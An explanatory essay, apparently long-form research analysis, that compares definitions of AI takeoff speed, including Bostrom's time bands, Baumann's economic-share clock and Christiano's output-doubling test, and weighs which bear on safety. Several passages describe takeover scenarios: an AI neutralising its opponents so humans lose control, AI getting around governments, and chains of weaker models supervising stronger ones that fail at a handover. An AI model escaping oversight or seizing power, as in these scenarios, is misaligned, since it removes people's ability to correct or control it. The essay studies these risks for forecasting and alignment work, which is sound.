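As the model's accuracy on each symbol rises from 50 to 80 per cent, its score on whole answers stays low, reaching only 11 per cent. As accuracy rises from 80 to 99 per cent, the whole-answer score climbs to 90 per cent. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the improvement in arithmetic looked smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, which required either an exact match or the correct multiple-choice option. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

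Wei and his colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement. Still, partial credit isn't always the better measure. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one fatal error doesn't run. A model that gets nine symbols out of ten right may be of little use, so a jump in usefulness can be real even if the underlying skill rises smoothly. Partial credit helps forecasters, though exact-match scoring may be closer to what users experience.

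The scoring doesn't seem to explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, which is their average error at predicting the next piece of text. On some tests, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The threshold remained with smoother scoring rules. That looks like a kink in the relation between loss and ability, although loss itself falls gradually as developers add compute.

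Even a threshold of this kind can sometimes be predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave models extra training on the test in question and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models. By tracking how the threshold moved with the amount of extra training, they could sometimes predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. A laboratory that quadruples its compute every year could therefore get up to a year's notice of a jump that its ordinary test scores would not have shown.

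## If takeoff is defined by elapsed time, when does the clock start and stop?

If takeoff is defined by elapsed time, an analyst needs only two dates, when AI reaches a lower level of capability and when it reaches a higher one. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether the record shows a kink or a steep curve. But writers disagree about which two levels to use, and some doubt that calendar time is the right measure.

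### Bostrom's three bands

Bostrom starts the clock when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and stops it at strong superintelligence. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he defines strong superintelligence as intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. He calls the takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

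He divided the range this way because the time available affects how people can respond. Over decades, governments and other institutions could react to each development, and developers could test slightly more powerful systems one after another. Over minutes or days, hardly anyone could react, so what happens inside a single project matters much more. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that a slower takeoff leaves more time for safety work in which each result builds on the last. It also gives competitors a chance to catch up, which may keep the balance of power closer to the existing one.

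The definition also avoids some of the trouble with scales. If capability *I* grows at a rate *g*(*I*), the time it takes to rise from level *A* to level *B* is

*T* = ∫ d*I*/*g*(*I*), with *I* running from *A* to *B*.

Scoring every system on a different scale changes the scores for levels *A* and *B*, but not the dates when AI reaches them. A new scale can therefore change the shape of a curve without changing the elapsed time, as long as it gives the two levels different scores.

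Bostrom's bands classify the earlier examples as most people would. The ten-day hyperbola counts as fast and the 118-year rise as slow, even though only the slow one has a break, which comes at its start.

### When is AI at human level?

The bands are only as clear as the two levels they run between, human level and strong superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo repeats the bands in an article for AI Impacts and adds that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. *Superintelligence 6* describes two further marks between these levels in Bostrom's own diagram, the crossover to self-driven improvement and the point where one system is as capable as all of human civilisation. Someone could reasonably stop the clock at either mark.

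The start is harder to define. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann expects AI to keep a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses from ours, just as programs became superhuman at chess while still lacking common sense. AI will match people at every intellectual task only once it has fixed its worst weakness, and by then it will vastly surpass them at most tasks. He concludes that "human-level AI" marks the end of the transition rather than its beginning.

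Suppose AI's scores in programming, science and common sense all double every year, and the human level is 100 in each. AI reaches 100 in programming in year 0, in science in year 3 and in common sense in year 8, when its programming score is already 25,600. If superintelligence means at least 1,000 in all three, AI reaches it about 11.3 years after year 0. The takeoff lasts 3.3 years if the clock starts when AI matches people in all three fields, but 11.3 years if it starts when AI matches them in the first.

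Baumann instead proposes timing how long autonomous AI takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the world's economic activity. Ordinary software doesn't count, because it doesn't make its own decisions in the relevant sense. To measure acceleration, he would compare the time from 10 to 50 per cent with the time from 50 to 90. If the share followed the usual S-shaped logistic curve, the two times would be equal, so a much shorter second half would mean the change was speeding up more than that curve predicts.

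Timing takeoff by AI's share of the economy works whether AI is a single powerful system or many modest ones, and it doesn't require deciding when a machine is "human-level". But it partly measures how quickly businesses adopt AI. Baumann suggests that if capable AI exists and nobody deploys it, we could ask what share of the economy it could take over. That removes the effect of adoption, but it replaces something economists could try to measure with a judgement about what AI could do.

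One reply to Raemon's 2024 post on the word "slow" proposed starting the clock at "wakeup", when AI is capable enough to make senior government officials realize that AGI and superintelligence are approaching. The clock would stop when a set of AI systems, working together, is capable of taking over the world. The table compares these endpoints with other proposals, including some that the reply listed as choices other people might make.

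| Proposal | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI reaches roughly human level | AI far exceeds humanity's combined intelligence |
| Baumann | Autonomous AI accounts for 10 per cent of the economy | It accounts for 90 per cent |
| Wakeup to takeover | Senior officials wake up to AGI | AI systems could take over the world |
| Research speed | AI research runs at twice, or ten times, its earlier speed | AI comes near the limits of intelligence |

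The wakeup proposal picks out the period in which governments might take unprecedented action, which makes it useful for planning. But as its proposer admits, both ends of the period are vague, and they depend on who is in office and how well institutions could fight a rogue AI. The proposal can also make a takeoff look short only because officials were slow to notice it. The clock would never stop if, as some people think, even a superintelligence could not take over the world.

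### Moving the start on one curve

The choice of endpoints can change whether a takeoff counts as hard or soft, even when everyone agrees on the curve. On the three-year hyperbola, *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), going from level *A* to level *B* takes (1/*A* − 1/*B*) × 3 years.

| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Elapsed time | Bostrom's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 18 months | Moderate |
| 10 | 1,000 | 108 days | Moderate |
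| 100 | 1,000 | 10 days | Fast |
| 500 | 1,000 | 26 hours | Fast |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 11 days | Fast |

Lowering the start from 100 to 10 makes the takeoff eleven times as long and moves it from fast to moderate. Raising the end from a thousand to a million adds about a day. When growth is faster than exponential, AI spends most of its time at the lower levels, so the choice of start affects the takeoff's length far more than the choice of end. When growth is exponential, a tenfold change in either changes the length by the same amount.

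The definition is less useful without agreed endpoints, but durations can still be informative. Two people who disagree about where to start the clock can each give the time from level 10 and the time from level 100, which shows whether they expect the same thing. The reply that proposed the wakeup endpoint recommended roughly this.

### Where fast becomes slow

Bostrom's bands leave a gap between fast takeoffs, which last up to days, and moderate ones, which last at least months, so a takeoff of three weeks has no obvious place. The bands are also wide. Five minutes and nine days both count as fast, although nine days is about 2,600 times as long.

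In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017), Gopal Sarma calls a takeoff hard if it takes minutes, hours or days and soft if it takes, perhaps, many months or years. He says there is no precise boundary between the two. A ten-month takeoff would be soft by Sarma's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, but it could be hard by the LessWrong wiki's, which allows a hard takeoff to last months.

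This is a fairly weak objection. Plenty of useful words have arbitrary cut-offs, and we can avoid the problem by stating the duration, as in "a ten-month takeoff". The discontinuity definition needs cut-offs too, such as the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts uses. The cut-offs would matter more if a law or a company's safety policy depended on them. Even then, no single cut-off would suit every purpose, because a company can recall a product much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty.

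### Economic and political time

Baumann also questions whether calendar time is the right measure. If emulated human brains or biologically enhanced people have already made the whole world move twenty times as fast when powerful AI arrives, a one-year takeoff might allow as much activity as twenty years do now. He suggests two other ways to measure a takeoff's length.

*Economic time* adjusts for growth. The world economy currently doubles about every twenty years, so each doubling counts as twenty years:

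economic years = 20 × log₂(output at the end ÷ output at the start).

If output quadrupled during a two-year takeoff, the takeoff would last forty economic years. Baumann thinks a takeoff could plausibly be quite fast in physical time but much slower in economic or political time. The measure fails if the economy stops growing or shrinks, because economic time would then stop or run backwards.

Economic time has a more serious problem when AI itself causes the growth. A takeoff that multiplies output by a thousand lasts about 199 economic years whether it takes a decade or a weekend. Economic time measures how much the economy grew, but not how long anyone had to respond. It seems a good substitute for calendar time only if people speed up along with the economy, as the emulated or enhanced people in Baumann's example would. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* tries to address this directly by counting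 the useful safety work humanity could do between the two levels.

*Political time* adjusts for changes in values and in the relative power of people and institutions. Ten political years bring ten times as much change as an average year does now. There is no agreed measure of such change, and Baumann points out that the number of ordinary years this takes also depends on how change accumulates. If it follows a steady trend, ten times the usual annual change takes ten ordinary years. If it is a random walk, in which each year's change is as likely to undo earlier changes as to add to them, the typical total grows only with the square root of time, so the same amount takes a hundred years. Political time can also diverge from economic time. Politics might lag behind a sudden economic boom, while an economic collapse could bring much political change.

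In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests a clock based on physical technology. She takes the average pace of improvement in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics over the past twenty years, then asks how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring once AI had automated scientists' intellectual work. On her "fast" view, this eventually reaches centuries of progress per calendar year. A country with a six-month lead in AI might then have weapons centuries ahead of its rivals', so calendar time would greatly understate its advantage.

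### What a pause does to the clock

The length of a takeoff also depends on what AI developers decide. In August 2026 OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Later that month, Anthropic reported it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, which it said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards.

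These pauses show that developers can stop the process for a while, but they aren't evidence that a takeoff had begun. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve economic indicators, reports "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present", although a takeoff confined to laboratories might not show up in economic data.

If a two-week pause stopped all progress during the ten-day takeoff, the takeoff would last 24 days. The returns to inputs would be unchanged, since developers would only have stopped adding inputs. If researchers kept designing experiments during the pause, they might catch up afterwards, and the pause would lengthen the takeoff by less than two weeks.

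The measured length of a takeoff also depends on whether we time one project or the most advanced AI anywhere. Suppose the leading project pauses at level 100 and a rival four days behind carries on. The rival reaches 1,000 on day 14, ten days before the leader. The pause has lengthened the leader's takeoff by fourteen days but the world's by only four.

A defender of the elapsed-time definition can call this the right result, since a pause does give people more time. Cotra would welcome a slowdown if it gave the world a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200. But elapsed time then depends on more than the technology. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI could predict takeoffs of 10 and 24 days because they disagree about what companies will do.

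Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by stating their assumptions about policy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how timelines or capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. A takeoff forecast could give one duration with a pause and another without.

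### Change in the AI and change in the world

In 2017 Sarma argued that takeoff speed refers to how fast the AI's intelligence changes, not how fast we see the world change. He thought the phrase "intelligence explosion" had misled people into picturing sudden, massive disruption. He argued that if designers have given the AI the right values and those values are stable, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, because a more intelligent system would act with more precision and insight.

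The distinction is useful, but the conclusion is doubtful. Nothing in the argument limits how quickly a well-meaning superintelligence would act, and the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the design is correct. Sarma himself says that a soft takeoff matters in practice because people may be able to intervene if the first systems have serious design flaws.

AI's intelligence and its influence on the world can take very different lengths of time to grow. Suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence in ten days inside a laboratory, and its inventions then take fifteen years to spread through factories and hospitals. The takeoff is fast if measured by the AI's intelligence, but it could last most of those fifteen years if measured by AI's share of the economy, as Baumann proposes. Kokotajlo's summary of takeoff is also based on AI's influence on the world, which goes from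 small to overwhelming.

Sarma and colleagues use "takeoff" for the rise in capability and "diffusion" for its spread through the economy. They note that some people find a rapid takeoff with slow diffusion particularly worrying, because outsiders would see little of it until developers decided to deploy the systems. The laboratories hold the most informative data about AI's part in AI research, such as internal productivity figures. So outsiders might not learn either of the two dates the elapsed-time test needs until the takeoff was over.

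### Speed without the other ideas

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids the phrase "human level" in defining takeoff. He calls it the transition from some level of capability, A, which is more advanced than today's, to a much higher and riskier level, B. He then gives separate definitions to five ideas that people often run together:

- A *fast* takeoff goes from A to B very rapidly.
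- A *discontinuous* takeoff is much faster than some extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- A *concentrated* takeoff leaves one actor or group with far more powerful AI than anyone else.
- In an *intelligence explosion*, feedback loops driven by AI make capability grow explosively for at least some time.
- In *recursive self-improvement*, a particular system repeatedly improves itself.

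A takeoff can be fast without being any of the other four. For example, Carlsmith notes that a hardware overhang could make a takeoff fast without a feedback loop. He also doesn't think serious danger requires any of the five. His definition of a fast takeoff doesn't put a number on "very rapidly", so it has the same cut-off problem as Bostrom's.

Sarma and colleagues are less consistent about this. (Language models drafted most of their text, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised.) They say they focus mainly on the path of capability, which they associate with Bostrom's clock time, but they describe the "gradual" position as continuous, observable improvement. They then suggest that even a forecast of AGI within a few years may be compatible with a gradual takeoff, because the path from there need not be discontinuous. But a takeoff without discontinuities could be fast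 or slow by Bostrom's clock.

Their third position does fit a definition based on elapsed time, because it is a claim about duration. It holds that a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research and development from superintelligence, either because improving algorithms brings diminishing returns or because AI can't easily speed up progress in hardware, data or theory. This could be true whether the curve was smooth or had a kink at the beginning.

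### How soon and how fast

The date at which human-level AI arrives is also separate from the speed of takeoff. A short timeline can come with a slow takeoff, for example if human-level AI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence follows in 2048. Takeoff could also be fast after a long timeline, with human-level AI arriving in 2060 and superintelligence ten days later. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect a short timeline and a slow takeoff, in which something they would call AGI arrives within a few years but takes a very long time to transform the physical world.

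The two questions are related, though. Cotra thinks that if takeoff is slower, human-level AI will probably also take longer to arrive. Both answers also depend on the chosen definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines. Question wording may explain some of that 69-year difference, since it alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

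Cotra also notes that people with the shortest timelines tend to use "AGI" for a less advanced system, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. On the three-year hyperbola, someone who applies the term at level 10 will say that AGI arrives 99 days earlier than someone who applies it at level 100, and that the takeoff lasts 108 days instead of ten, even though both expect AI to reach level 1,000 on the same day.

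## Does a test based on economic doublings avoid both problems?

Christiano's 2018 test avoids the dispute over endpoints because it uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". An observer needs only a record of world output, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The test also doesn't require anyone to choose an earlier trend to extrapolate, as the discontinuity definition does.

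### Why four years and one year

Output has to grow by about 19 per cent a year to double in four years, roughly six times its recent pace, and by 100 per cent to double in one. Christiano wanted to know whether the world would spend any time between ordinary growth and 100 per cent a year. On the view he opposes, growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period of intermediate growth at, say, 30 per cent.

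This makes the test a hybrid, worded in terms of elapsed time but meant to detect an intermediate stage in which AI is already changing the world a great deal and is still much weaker than it will become. He also offers a version in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.

The word "complete" in the test is essential: the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, almost every takeoff would count as slow. Unless output has recently fallen, any year in which it doubles lies inside a four-year interval in which it at least doubles.

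Christiano chose economic output because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. If takeoff is slow, he expects it to become obvious that AI will transform the world well before the most dangerous systems exist. Researchers could then try different approaches to safety, and policymakers could learn what they were dealing with. But this would all happen within a few years, so he thinks people could still easily fail to prepare.

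He expects a slow takeoff partly for financial reasons. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could probably have raised half as much to train a less powerful AI that would still transform the world, and would have made enormous profits for those six months. Competition for those profits should lead companies to build the intermediate systems. He also argues that businesses are slow to adopt today's AI but would quickly adopt very powerful AI, so they should take an intermediate time to adopt AI in between.

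Yudkowsky's objection that weaker systems need not have proportionate effects also applies to the half-price system. He grants that a company might make a lot of money for six months from, say, superhuman translation, but that wouldn't double world output.

### What the test does to smooth curves

Christiano's wording doesn't mention continuity, so it's worth working out how his test classifies curves without any break. The calculation that follows is not his. It uses the equation that Roodman fitted to economic history,

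d*Y*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*^(1+*B*),

where *Y* is world output, *s* sets the pace and *B* is above zero. If τ is the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, *Y* is proportional to τ^(−1/*B*), so output doubles whenever τ shrinks to 2^(−*B*) of its earlier value. A doubling that begins with τ years left therefore takes

τ × (1 − 2^(−*B*)) years,

and each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before.

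The first one-year doubling begins when τ = 1/(1 − 2^(−*B*)). The four-year doubling begins with four times as much time left and ends when τ = 4 × 2^(−*B*)/(1 − 2^(−*B*)). It ends by the time the one-year doubling begins only if 4 × 2^(−*B*) is at least 1, which means *B* is at most 2.

| *B* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Four-year doubling, in years before infinity | First one-year doubling begins, in years before infinity | Verdict |
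|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | 0.68 | 12.6 to 8.6 | 3.2 | Slow |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 to 4 | 2 | Slow |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5.3 to 1.3 | 1.3 | Borderline |
| 3 | 0.125 | 4.6 to 0.6 | 1.1 | Fast |

With *B* = 1, output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, so the takeoff is slow. With *B* = 3, the one-year doubling begins while the four-year one is still under way, so the takeoff is fast. Yet the second curve has no jump, kink or new growth mode. Growth passes through every intermediate rate, but too quickly for output to double on the way. Growth takes 6.7 years to rise from 10 to 30 per cent a year if *B* = 1, and 2.2 years if *B* = 3.

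The pace *s* doesn't appear in the condition. Multiplying it by a hundred would make the curve reach infinity sooner but wouldn't change the test's result, provided the curve starts early enough to include a four-year doubling. The eight-and-two version gives the same limit on *B*, because on these curves the limit depends on the ratio between the two doubling times, which is four to one in both versions. The test therefore measures how sharply growth accelerates, regardless of how long the takeoff lasts.

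This means, oddly, that the ten-day takeoff would count as slow if world output had followed its curve for long enough, since that curve has *B* = 1. Breaks in growth don't determine the result either. Suppose growth jumps overnight from 3 to 20 per cent a year, stays there for four years, then jumps to 100 per cent. Output roughly doubles between the two jumps, so the test counts this takeoff as slow, even though it counts the smooth curve with *B* = 3 as fast. In Martin's simulated takeoffs, the gradual run had a four-year doubling and the sudden one didn't, which makes the test look more closely tied to continuity than it is.

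### Has the world economy ever failed the test?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same ratio to the past, looking for any time when world output doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n years or fewer. It uses estimates collected on Wikipedia, most of them by the economist Bradford DeLong.

The researchers found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which include the beginning of agriculture. Records for that period are sparse, but the researchers think an earlier doubling within 24,000 years is unlikely, because at the rate of growth just before 10,000 BC a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

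The industrial revolution passes Christiano's test because, whether or not it began a new growth mode, the economy went through intermediate doublings. A takeoff that failed the test would therefore have no precedent in the past five thousand years. This gives his forecast some support, though not much. The only two failures coincide with one of the few great changes in how people live, so someone who expects AI to be a change of that size could cite them against his forecast.

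The rule can count recovery from a collapse as a takeoff. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300, though it hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before. This period would be on the list if output had not doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. But output fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery, which AI Impacts suspects is a different kind of event. Similarly, if a disaster halved world output and the economy recovered within a year, the one-year doubling would come first and the takeoff would count as "fast", even without any advance in AI.

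### A small sector that grows steadily

A presentation called *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds* uses the term "impact takeoff speed" for how quickly AI's effect on the world increases. Christiano's test measures this well, because economists already estimate world output, and growth of 19 per cent a year would be so far above modern rates that errors in the estimates would hardly matter. The test works as a measure of how AI itself is improving only if the economy responds promptly.

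*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that economic output could respond very late to progress in AI. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. While the AI part is tiny, even its rapid growth barely changes total output. AI could therefore improve gradually for years without much effect on output until it was about to transform the world.

Christiano replied with a calculation. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when the two are equal, because AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output over the next year and the total goes from 200 to 400. Four years before that year begins, AI output was close to zero, so the total almost doubles in those four years, and any growth in human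 output would complete the doubling.

The dividing line falls where the AI sector grows about threefold a year. The table extends his example by having human output grow at 3 per cent a year and compares two growth rates for AI. Output first doubles within a single year in year 5.

| Growth of world output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output triples every year | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | 100% |
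| AI output grows tenfold every year | 3% | 3% | 4% | 14% | 100% |

Over the first four years, output rises 2.2-fold in the upper row, which makes the takeoff slow, and by only about 26 per cent in the lower row, which makes it fast. AI output grows exponentially at a constant rate in each row. So the objection is right that a takeoff can fail the test without any break in AI progress, but the AI sector has to be growing very quickly for this to happen.

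When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought the output of the most general AI systems was growing faster than threefold a year. He expected several things to slow this growth or soften its effect. People and AI should produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI would add a lot to output before it could replace anyone. Chips and large experiments would remain scarce even when research labour became plentiful. Investment, which was driving much of the growth, would become harder to scale up once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Another participant in the discussion thought the gain from combining people and AI would be negligible, but said he would expect a slow takeoff if he changed his mind about this.

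Christiano also listed reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Although few people work in AI research, most AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could accelerate once that labour equalled millions of people, long before it equalled the billions in the whole workforce. He raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Most of the increase came from takeoffs close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance to scenarios in which AI leaps from having little effect to having an overwhelming one.

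Other forecasters were similarly divided. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 221 people gave a slow takeoff a 57 per cent chance as of April 2025 (*Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output*, 2018). In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, Kiely (2020) asked on the same site about any four-year doubling before 2050, and forecasters put the chance at 43 per cent as of October 2025. A slow takeoff has to include a four-year doubling, so it can't be more likely than such a doubling over the same period. The two figures are compatible only if many forecasters answering the first question assumed a takeoff would happen or were thinking of dates after 2050.

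### What counts as output

World output is the total value of things like haircuts, steel and software, so it depends on how statisticians value each of them. Suppose that people buy goods in fixed proportions and initially spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, a basket that used to cost $100 costs $55, and the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50, and the money buys twice as much. The second case is a far greater technical achievement, but it raises output only slightly more than the first.

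Another method gives a very different result. If people do buy ten thousand times as many of the cheap goods, and statisticians value them at the old prices, measured output rises about five-thousandfold. Statistical offices avoid most of this distortion by regularly updating the prices they use, but during a takeoff relative prices could change more in a year than they used to in a century. One respectable index might then show a one-year doubling while another does not.

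Christiano accepts a version of this problem. He thinks it fairly likely that a takeoff would be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on how much weight AI research receives relative to other intellectual work. He prefers a measure in which imagined alien accountants value each activity on Earth by everything it will eventually yield. By that measure, heavy investment in AI would count as output before it produced results, and he thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely. The measure suits his purpose, but it gives up much of the test's practical advantage, because a statistical office would have to forecast the takeoff before it could carry out the valuation.

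### Power before growth

Kokotajlo, the corresponding author on the AI Impacts study, is also the test's most thorough critic. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that what matters is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks this could easily come years before output speeds up, although he doesn't claim to be certain.

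Economic growth has to wait while companies design products and robots, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. Gaining political or military power may require fewer steps. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be cheap as an adviser to a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so that AI which could accelerate the economy never reaches the market. Barnett adds in a comment that economists studying earlier technologies, such as steam engines and electric dynamos, have found that the costs of reorganising around a major new technology can reduce output at first.

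Kokotajlo gives one scenario for each way the test could mislead. In the first, AI research advances steadily and visibly, with profitable products and small failures that serve as warnings. But new technology takes several years to spread, and in that time AI becomes vastly more powerful. Economic growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 300 without a period at 30. The test classes this takeoff as fast, although people had plenty of notice.

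In the second scenario, a government takes over a country's large computing centres and uses them to scale up existing designs, producing a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and humans soon lose control, but it is too expensive to transform the economy. Shortages of computing power and leftover restrictions slow it further, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which makes this a slow takeoff by the test.

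He would define a slow takeoff by how far five conditions hold before the point of no return: small failures give warning, AI systems are diverse, alarm is widespread, many projects share in the progress, and the world is already changing fast. He admits these conditions are hard to make precise but thinks the effort is worthwhile.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano wasn't convinced. He still expects growth to speed up first, because AI products should have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could use each version in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. This is persuasive for software but less so for construction, farming or medicine, where much work remains after someone finds a better design.

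The two sides also disagree about a historical precedent. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but Kokotajlo dates the real acceleration of world output to around 1850. He infers that a lasting shift in power can come before growth accelerates. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate, sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, whereas the usual estimates of world population growth over that period are nearer fiftyfold.

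Kokotajlo answered with figures showing that world output had grown by more than 0.14 per cent a year in several earlier centuries, and said an observer would have recognised a new era only around 1700. But he conceded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. The exchange weakens his example more than his argument. It also suggests that the output of the leading countries, the measure both of them preferred, would be a better early signal than the world total.

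### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky's objection is stronger, because he expects growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence kills everyone within seconds, so rapid growth would never appear in the statistics. If taking apart the solar system over a few days counts as a doubling of output, he would predict that no four-year doubling will precede it. If it doesn't count, neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling may ever happen, and the test would have no result.

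His reason is that regulation, more than technology, holds back most of the economy. In 2021 he said that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it. Houses, medical devices and aircraft face similar obstacles. He expected AI that designs all of these faster to change little until it was powerful enough to get around governments, and by then it would be too late. Christiano replied that better technology would still help with factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He thought some countries might refuse to build such things, but that it was unlikely all of them would.

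There may also be too little time for a four-year doubling to finish. If superintelligence were three years away and doubled output soon after it arrived, the takeoff would count as fast by this test, however smoothly AI had improved. Yudkowsky raised a similar case, in which the AI field starts to feel crazy and the world ends less than four years later. Christiano answered that some important assumptions behind his forecast would then have failed, and that he wouldn't have much confidence in it.

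Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to an agreed prediction with a lower threshold, world growth of 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, but said he would accept it as the beginning of Christiano's scenario if AI was clearly the cause and the economy wasn't just recovering from a pandemic. How much warning it would give of a one-year doubling depends on how fast AI output grows. In the five-year example, if AI output triples annually, growth reaches 10 per cent two full years before the doubling begins. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first year above 10 per cent is the last year before the doubling begins.

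## Which definition tracks what matters for safety?

A definition is useful for safety work if classifying a takeoff as hard or soft would change what people do about it. In 2020, Martin wrote in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* that the objective time a takeoff lasts matters more than whether progress is continuous. A commenter replied that discontinuities determine which research agendas will work, and that elapsed time has very little influence on this.

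Each partly accepted the other's view. Martin still cared about discontinuities because he thought they imply a much quicker takeoff, and because big ones would probably make incremental safety methods fail. The commenter conceded that elapsed time might matter more for strategy and policy, but guessed that even there the choice of institutions would depend on whether to expect a discontinuity.

Martin is wrong that a discontinuity always means a quick takeoff, since growth that jumps from 3 to 6 per cent a year would still take more than a century to produce a thousandfold rise. But his point about small steps is close to the commenter's. They still disagree about how much the elapsed time matters if the steps are small enough.

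### Weaker systems supervising stronger ones

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. People may be unable to judge the work of a system far more capable than they are, so researchers have proposed working in stages. People would first align a system about as capable as themselves, then use it to help supervise a slightly stronger one, and so on. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), groups of weaker AI systems jointly supervise a stronger one.

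*Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this approach depends on continuous progress. If capability rises continuously, some systems will be "somewhere in between", such as ones that reason fairly generally but are still bad at planning to harm anyone. Researchers can practise on these systems, so they probably get more than one attempt at alignment.

Suppose a supervisor can reliably judge systems up to twice as capable as itself. A system at level 100 can then supervise one at 200, which can supervise one at 400, and so on up to 1,000. If developers can build nothing between 100 and 1,000, this chain of supervision fails at the first handover. More time would help only if researchers used it to find a different method. Martin suggests ambitious value learning, in which an AI learns what people value in full, but this would have to work the first time.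 All of this supports the commenter's view.

Martin also claims that staged supervision could work in a very fast takeoff, provided it was continuous, because the intermediate systems would still exist. We can test this on the ten-day curve, where AI takes five and a half days to go from 100 to 200, then just under another three days to reach 400, another 33 hours to reach 800 and less than seven more hours to reach 1,000. If each handover runs automatically in an hour, there is time for all four. If people need a week to examine each new system, AI will pass 200 before they finish the first examination.

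Martin's claim holds only if AI systems do the supervising without waiting for people. People would then have little chance to catch a mistake before the next system inherited it. If each handover has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the designers' intentions, four in a row succeed about 96 per cent of the time, but forty in a row only about 67 per cent. Smaller steps mean more handovers, so they help only if they also make each handover safer.

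Time affects the choice of research agenda in another way. Martin thinks that if takeoff is slow as well as continuous, advanced AI may grow out of current machine learning, and a narrower approach to alignment may then be best. On his account, researchers would choose different methods for slow and fast continuous takeoffs, so the commenter seems to understate the influence of time.

### The size of a step

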